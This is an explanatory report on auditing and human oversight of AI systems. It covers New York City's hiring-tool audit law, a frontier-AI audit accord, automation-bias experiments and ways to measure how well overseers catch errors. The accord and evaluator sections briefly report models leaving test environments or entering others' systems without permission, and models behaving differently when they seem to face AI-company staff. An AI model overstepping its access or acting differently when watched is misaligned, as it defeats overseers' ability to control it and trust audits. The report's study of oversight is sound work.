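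An organisation that hires an outside auditor still controls the terms of the audit. The benefits agency could hire a firm to check only whether the system's software is secure, then announce that the system had "passed an independent audit" although nobody had looked at wrongful refusals. A public authority can decide for itself what to examine. Parliament's audit office could demand the agency's files on refusals and publish its findings, but it would probably have hundreds of other bodies to inspect and few staff who understand machine learning.

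Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and found that their designs vary widely. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make organisations accountable for their algorithms, because too much depends on how the audits are arranged, as New York City's attempt at auditing illustrates.

### New York City's Local Law 144

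Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance*, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to help screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit of it every year, post the results on its website and notify applicants about the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome.

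The audit compares how the tool treats people of different races and genders, and combinations of the two. Its main result is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects candidates is

selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool advances 400 men and 300 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

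The ratio also has little to do with whether the tool makes good choices. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 for every large group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify further problems with the data and with the groups that the audits cover. They work for an auditing firm and built a tool for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also first-hand experience of it.

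For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the two documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, about 3%.

Those figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or put the audit where the students could not find it. An employer can also decide that the law does not apply to it. The rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no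 audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is not covered by it.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That might mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private. Publishing a bad ratio could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the penalty for ignoring the law. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

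A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) also found few audits. It turned up 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits that the search could find. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools after the law came in, which may explain part of the gap.

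Even a published audit can be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide much, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit may exclude data from certain periods as long as it discloses the choice. Access is especially difficult because most employers lease their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine the supplier's software and training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not suppliers elsewhere.

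### What the state comptroller found

Enforcement falls to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relies on complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because an applicant who does not know that software screened her has no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). When they made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. They found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).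 The comptroller said in an announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The difference between one and 17 supports the case for public inspection, because the comptroller was independent of both the employers and the department. It also shows that public inspection can fail, since the department is a public authority too and missed nearly all of what the comptroller found. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that the city has promised to improve.

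The comptroller has since audited New York City's use of AI. According to City & State (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. An agency that omits a system, by mistake or on purpose, may therefore escape review. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### The White House accord

The companies that build the most capable models have also accepted outside audit, through a promise instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had left test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission.

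The accord describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company acts.

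The accord set no dates. After a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies, with SpaceX now in the place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
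- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments are all voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, because the companies "will aim" to convene it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

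The auditor's job is also vague. In Mascellino's account of the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working, while in the December statement the auditor will "monitor model safety". These could be quite different jobs. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without testing a model, whereas monitoring suggests regular contact with the model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start without a standard to check against, since the companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal.

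Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to examine a narrow part of them, another could commission a thorough review from a firm with no ties to it, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

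One way to make such differences visible is to grade audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A customer or regulator could then ask which level of audit a company had bought.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In an essay of 12 September 2026, two weeks before the accord, Amodei made a more demanding proposal. He argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models, and that outside evaluators should work inside the companies to verify that they do. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive security, legal or proprietary information, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

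*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) collects reactions from people who know audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that evaluators who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards also expects "cultural capture", and believes that commercial and political interests would determine what the company removes from a report.

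*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes the same complaint about METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. Amodei compares his plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but the comparison fails on this point because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

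It also matters whether people outside the companies trust the auditors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. An auditor fully independent of Anthropic could still fail to reassure people who think the auditor has its own agenda.

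A standards body might make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could choose each company's auditor, but its own independence would then depend on who paid for it and appointed its leaders.

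### Inside knowledge, fees and evidence

Those who doubt outside audits argue that outsiders know too little. Schuett made this point in defence of internal auditors, and Chiodo partly agrees. He thinks that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need to talk to people. He also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which would require many scarce specialists.

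In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that advanced models behave differently when the task stays the same and only the user's apparent identity changes. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. If a model can recognise an auditor, the audit may record better behaviour than the public gets. Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced, because reviewing past conversations does not reveal problems that have yet to occur.

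The objection about money applies to every audit that the organisation buys. Suppose the benefits agency pays a firm €60,000 a year for an audit. If the firm reports that the system wrongly refuses hundreds of families, the agency may hire a more lenient one next time. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still selects and pays them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. It found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some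 of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. It is hard to tell which change mattered most because the researchers made them together, and pollution is easier to measure than the fairness of a benefits decision. Still, the experiment is good evidence that dependence on fees distorts audits and that a different method of payment can help.

An organisation with an outside auditor still needs a review function, because the auditor has to know where to look. Suppose she draws 500 of the agency's 40,000 files at random. Only about 25 will come from applicants with irregular earnings, for whom the system wrongly recommends refusal 9% of the time instead of 3%. She should expect to find about two wrong recommendations among those 25, compared with about one at the 3% rate, and chance could easily explain that difference. If she draws 300 files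 from this group alone, she should expect to find about 27 instead of nine, which is very unlikely to be chance.

To draw the second sample, she needs records that identify these applicants and a reason to suspect that the system treats them badly. The review team's monthly reports and the caseworkers' recorded overrides could provide both, if the agency has kept them. She should also choose some files without the agency's help, in case the review team has overlooked a group or the director has told it not to look.

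## Do overseers catch errors, and does accountability help them?

An auditor who checks the caseworkers' recorded overrides for faults assumes that caseworkers notice at least some wrong recommendations. Experiments support that assumption but also show that people miss many errors, and that the number depends on the task, the kind of error and what the person can check. Whether accountability helps is less certain, because few experiments have combined it with AI advice.

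### Physicians who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

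The physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group still received sound advice in half of its cases. If it did as well as the first group on those, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

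About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the others may have avoided the planted errors because they never opened the advice. Since both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether participants would have done better without it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage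 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial.

The traffic light depends on the checking models detecting the error. In the benefits agency, three models trained on the same old files might all misjudge applicants with irregular earnings, and the light would show green. A caseworker who trusted the light would then have less reason to read the file than if there were no light.

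Experience helps overseers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

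| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A tool whose suggestions are wrong 30% of the time is much worse than most products a hospital would buy, so these percentages do not carry over to ordinary practice. But the pattern is consistent with older research. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, which is a reason to take the caseworkers' workload seriously.

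*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that showing explanations next to an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when the advice is harder to verify. In one simulated study it cites, 223 health professionals were much more accurate with correct AI advice than they had been unaided, but less accurate with wrong advice.

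### Which errors people notice

A much larger experiment helps explain why catch rates vary. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves so they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

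Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the AI took a figure from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

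A caseworker is in a similar position to these participants when the recommendation shows a rent of €560 and the lease shows €650, because she can correct the error by comparing the two documents. But if the system has averaged an irregular worker's earnings over the wrong period, every figure may match the file, and she will notice the error only if she knows the rule. She should do better on such cases than an untrained online worker, provided she has kept up the skill of deciding them herself.

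Beck and colleagues also varied the work needed to reject a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right figure. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but it also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy did not suffer. An agency that demands written reasons only for overrides can expect a similar shift towards acceptance. That shift could do more harm if it led overseers to accept more wrong refusals, even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

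Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75, but this made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The sum may have been too small, or the participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. More effort also does not help someone find an error if they do not know the relevant rule.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Participants who were more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, so it does not show that an agency could improve its caseworkers' performance by making them more sceptical.

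### When the system discriminates

Discrimination is harder to correct than a wrong figure because each recommendation may look defensible by itself. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct discrimination. The researchers work mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

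Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

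The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

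The participants often went against the AI's advice, however. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The AI's modest influence was still enough to reverse the pattern of gender discrimination, so an agency could have a serious problem even if its staff often override the system.

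The design limits what the study can show about caseworkers. Participants were paid for choosing good performers, not for treating people equally, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. They also had no file to read and nobody to telephone, so they could not discover facts the system had missed. The experiment tests whether people will correct a bias they have been told about, and correcting such a bias probably depends mostly on changes outside the individual decision.

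In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. An employer that says nothing about discrimination therefore cannot count on its staff to raise it. Guidance and feedback might also help. The professionals wanted guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

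### Cases in which review works well

Some reviewers catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented information, in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Overseeing cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall.

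In these cases the reviewer can compare the output with something outside it, such as a recording, a scan report or her own memory of the consultation. Omissions are harder to spot in a drafted note because nothing on the page looks wrong. Similarly, a caseworker reviewing a benefits recommendation could strike out an allowance that the applicant never claimed, but she would have to think of a missing disability allowance herself before she could add it.

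These results suggest that human oversight sometimes works. They support a narrower use of it, in which the agency relies on caseworkers to catch errors they can detect from the file and uses another safeguard for the rest.

### When accountability improves judgement

If people miss errors because they do not look closely, having to explain their decisions might make them look more closely. Psychologists began testing this idea long before current AI systems existed. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

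Accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement. People should not know the audience's views.

When people know their audience's view, the easiest course is to agree with it. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argued that people who can predict what their audience expects adapt their account to it instead of aiming for accuracy. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected to justify their ratings or to earn a reward for accurate ones, and half heard that a supervisor had judged the interviewer negatively. Participants who expected to justify their ratings and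 knew the supervisor's opinion gave harsher ratings, and their overall level of rating was less accurate.

The other common problem is asking for reasons too late. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it when asked for reasons, and may become more certain of it. If the agency questions a caseworker only after a family complains, she will probably give a good argument for the refusal. She might have decided differently if she had expected the question while reading the file.

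Thinking more carefully does not always lead to better judgements. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. A caseworker who expects to be questioned could make too much of an untidy application form, so she needs to know the rules as well as feel responsible.

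The benefits agency falls short on some of these conditions. If caseworkers answer to a director who is known to have a savings target, they have a reason to accept refusals and question approvals. It would be better for them to explain a random selection of their decisions to the review team, as long as that team has no stake in how many claims the agency grants. Caseworkers should know about this arrangement before they open a file.

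### Accountability and automated advice

The research on automation began with pilots and flight simulators. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated flight with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

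Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges. Yet they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. An agency that measured only average accuracy would therefore have missed how much worse people did when the aid failed.

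Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied accountability among professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling some pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots are already used to answering for the safety of an aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more carefully. This correlation is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more.

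Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, varied what students using an automated aid were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had not announced and followed its wrong instructions less often. Students accountable for a different part of the task, such as responding quickly, did not improve in the same way.

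This result is the most useful for the agency because it shows that the choice of standard matters. A caseworker who has to explain why she closed only six files yesterday is accountable for speed rather than accuracy. In a chapter on intelligence analysts, the National Academies treat the balance between timeliness and accuracy as something that should depend on the case, since some cases require rapid action and others leave time to think. A benefits agency could likewise set a strict deadline for emergency payments and a looser one for refusals.

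Later tests are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students do a simulated combat search with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time, and made some of them accountable. A thesis by Wilkins cites this study and the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), a study of 40 participants, found that accountability led people to share more resources in a task with an AI partner. Cooperating with an AI is different from catching its mistakes, and could even make people catch fewer of them.

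Neither the two trials with physicians and ChatGPT nor the study by Gaudeul and colleagues varied accountability. Beck and colleagues varied pay, which gives people a reason to be accurate but does not require them to explain anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. That is a fair reading, but most of the evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from students in simulations. This evidence justifies a trial in the benefits agency, but does not yet justify claiming that accountability will help the agency's overseers catch more errors.

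### Why the override rate misleads

Most organisations would not need a trial if they could find the answer in their records. The override rate is the obvious measure to try because software can count it automatically, but it shows little about how many errors overseers catch. Suppose the agency's system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and caseworkers override 200. The override rate is 2% regardless of how many of those 200 recommendations were wrong.

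Since each answer is yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a correct one creates a new error. The number of errors left is therefore

wrong recommendations + overrides − 2 × right overrides

If 120 of the 200 overrides are right, the caseworkers catch 24% of the 500 errors, miss 380 and create 80 new ones, leaving 460. If 190 are right, they catch 38%, miss 310 and create ten, leaving 320. The caseworkers remove a net 40 errors in the first case and 180 in the second, with the same override rate.

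| Overrides | Right overrides | Catch rate | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 24% | 80 | 460 |
| 200 | 190 | 38% | 10 | 320 |
| 600 | 200 | 40% | 400 | 700 |

In the last row, the caseworkers override three times as often and have the best catch rate, but they leave 200 more errors than the system would have made alone. Overseers reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. This becomes harder as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct recommendations to override by mistake. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together.

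The total gives every error the same weight, though errors are seldom equally serious. If the 400 new errors were small overpayments and the 200 correct overrides saved families from losing their homes, the caseworkers might have done more good than harm. The agency should therefore count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

Researchers sometimes use the agreement rate, which is 100% minus the override rate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. In both of the first two rows of the table, this figure would be 98%. The experiment also reports participants' accuracy, which is a better guide.

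### Deciding a sample of files again

To calculate the catch rate, the review team has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can find out from the random samples it uses to watch for drift, provided that experienced caseworkers decide those files again without seeing the system's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion may overstate the quality of their work, because the suggestion can mislead them all in the same direction.

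If the team draws 1,000 of the 10,000 files, it should expect to find about 50 wrong recommendations. If the first caseworkers corrected 12 of those, the estimated catch rate is 24%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, so even a review of 1,000 files gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate.

The team can do better by dividing the files into two groups. It could decide all 200 overridden files again and find that 120 of the overrides were right. It would then do the same for a sample of 500 of the 9,800 accepted files. If 19 of these have a wrong recommendation, there are probably about 370 among all the accepted files. The catch rate is again about 24%, with an interval of roughly 17 to 33%, but the team has decided 700 files instead of 1,000. It also learns how many correct recommendations the caseworkers overrode.

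The people who decide the files again also make mistakes. If they are wrong 2% of the time, they will report about ten false errors among the 500 accepted files, on top of the 19 real ones. A third person should therefore review every disagreement. Some disagreements will remain because the benefit rules allow more than one answer, and the team should report those separately instead of calling either caseworker wrong.

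This method measures how well overseers catch real errors in their ordinary work, including kinds nobody expected. But checking each file takes about as much work as making the original decision. The method can also miss an error that the file does not reveal. If the applicant never mentioned her second child, both caseworkers will probably reach the same wrong answer.

### Planted errors

The team can instead create errors for which it already knows the correct output. AESIA suggests that a system could include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on the system too much. In its example for the family aid system, the software proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the amount as wrong and enter the right range.

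AESIA has the provider build the mode and the deployer use it to test staff before the system goes live and to train them. The mode should work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training on cases that are known to be wrong, and says that overriding should not harm anyone's career where managers measure output.

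If caseworkers catch 24 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 33%. The team can rule out a true rate of 38% but not one of 30%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 20 to 28%. Both intervals are valid only if the chance of catching each error is independent of the others. If ten caseworkers see ten errors each, and two of the caseworkers are unusually careless, the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

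Even a precisely measured catch rate can differ from the rate in real work, because it depends on which errors are planted. Beck and colleagues would have reported 82% if they had planted only confused digits, and 31% if they had planted only misapplied rules. The team should copy the planted errors from real ones it has found by deciding files again, and keep the types of error in about the same proportions. The test also needs correct recommendations, or a caseworker could score 100% by rejecting everything.

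Caseworkers may also try harder in a test because they know somebody is testing them. Errors are usually more common in tests too. Half of the recommendations in the physicians' trials were wrong, compared with 5% in the agency's example. People soon learn to look for errors when every other file contains one, but they may stop looking when only one in 20 does.

Airport security deals with this by testing screeners during normal work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows an image of a complete bag that is not on the belt. Screeners press a button to report a threat, and the software immediately notifies them when they have caught or missed an artificial one. The airport can then measure how often screeners catch threats when they don't know which bags are tests.

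The benefits agency could copy the method by mixing fictional applications into the caseworkers' queues. This would be safer than altering a recommendation for a real family, as long as the software blocked any letter or payment and showed that the application was a test once the caseworker had decided. It would still go further than AESIA advises, so the agency should try it with a few applications first.

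Caseworkers are harder to test with planted cases than airport screeners are. A screener sees many bags in a shift, so an airport can collect enough results to assess each person. A caseworker handles about 400 files a year, and if one in 100 is a test, she sees only four. The agency can combine results from all its caseworkers to assess its overall performance, but four are too few to assess one caseworker. The right answer is also less clear in casework, because two competent caseworkers may disagree about an allowance, whereas a gun is either in the image or not. Finally, a caseworker who telephones a fictional applicant will discover the test unless a colleague answers as the applicant.

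If managers use the test results to punish individuals, caseworkers will have a reason to try to spot the tests rather than the errors. They may warn each other about suspicious names or reject anything unusual. The agency will learn more if it uses the results to change training, workloads and the system.

### A trial that could settle the question in one workplace

While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the law should require tests of human oversight. Green, who argues for institutional oversight, likewise wants agencies to show that their oversight works. For the benefits agency, a convincing test would compare caseworkers held accountable in the way Lerner and Tetlock recommend with colleagues who are not.

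The agency could randomly assign 50 caseworkers to each of two groups. One group would work as before. The other would know in advance that the review team would ask them to explain some of their decisions, chosen at random from both those that accepted the recommendation and those that overrode it. Both groups would receive the same mixture of fictional files with correct and wrong recommendations.

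The agency would need about 170 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 24 to 38%, and somewhat more because each caseworker sees several. Four per caseworker would give 200. If half of the fictional files carried correct recommendations, each caseworker would have to see eight fictional files, which would take a year at a rate of one in every 50 files. A trial of that length is useful because early effects can fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

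A higher catch rate would not be enough to show that accountability helps, so the review team should also re-decide a sample of real files from each group. This would show whether the improvement extends to real errors and whether accountable caseworkers wrongly overturn more correct recommendations. The team should also record how long each file takes, since waiting an extra month for a more careful decision harms a family.

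The same sample would show how many errors the system would have made without overrides. If caseworkers leave more wrong refusals than the system alone would have made, the agency should not count the caseworkers as a safeguard against wrong refusals, however accountable they are. If they remove many of the obvious errors but hardly any of those that affect irregular earnings, the agency could keep them to catch obvious errors and stop using the system for applicants with irregular earnings until the supplier has repaired it.

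## Do review functions find failing models and get them fixed?

To keep the system away from applicants with irregular earnings until the supplier repairs it, the agency's review team would have to find the fault and then get someone to stop the system or pay for the repair. A team can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Most public evidence on finding faults comes from hospitals, whose records show what happened to each patient and whose staff often publish research. Evidence on forcing a change comes mainly from a bank that lost $6.2 billion and from interviews with people who work on responsible AI in technology companies.

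### How Duke Health reviews clinical algorithms

Duke Health, the hospital system of Duke University in North Carolina, runs a programme called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Anyone who wants to use an electronic algorithm that may affect patient care must register it, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers formulas that doctors have agreed on as well as machine learning, so it includes simple calculations that current US bank guidance leaves out.

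Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists two co-chairs, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the hospital system's chief health information officer. Under them are three subcommittees, for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The subcommittee leaders include doctors, a biostatistician, a university lawyer and the head of the board that approves research on patients. The committee also has members from nursing, surgery and innovation. These people have the expertise and standing to challenge a model, but they are not all independent of the systems they review. The chief health information officer also plans the hospital's clinical software, which is a reason to share the chair with someone from the medical school.

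*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases that a model passes through. During development, its makers test it on old patient records. In silent evaluation, it runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not see the results. A limited group of clinicians then uses it while the team measures whether it helps. The hospital introduces it for general use only after these three phases.

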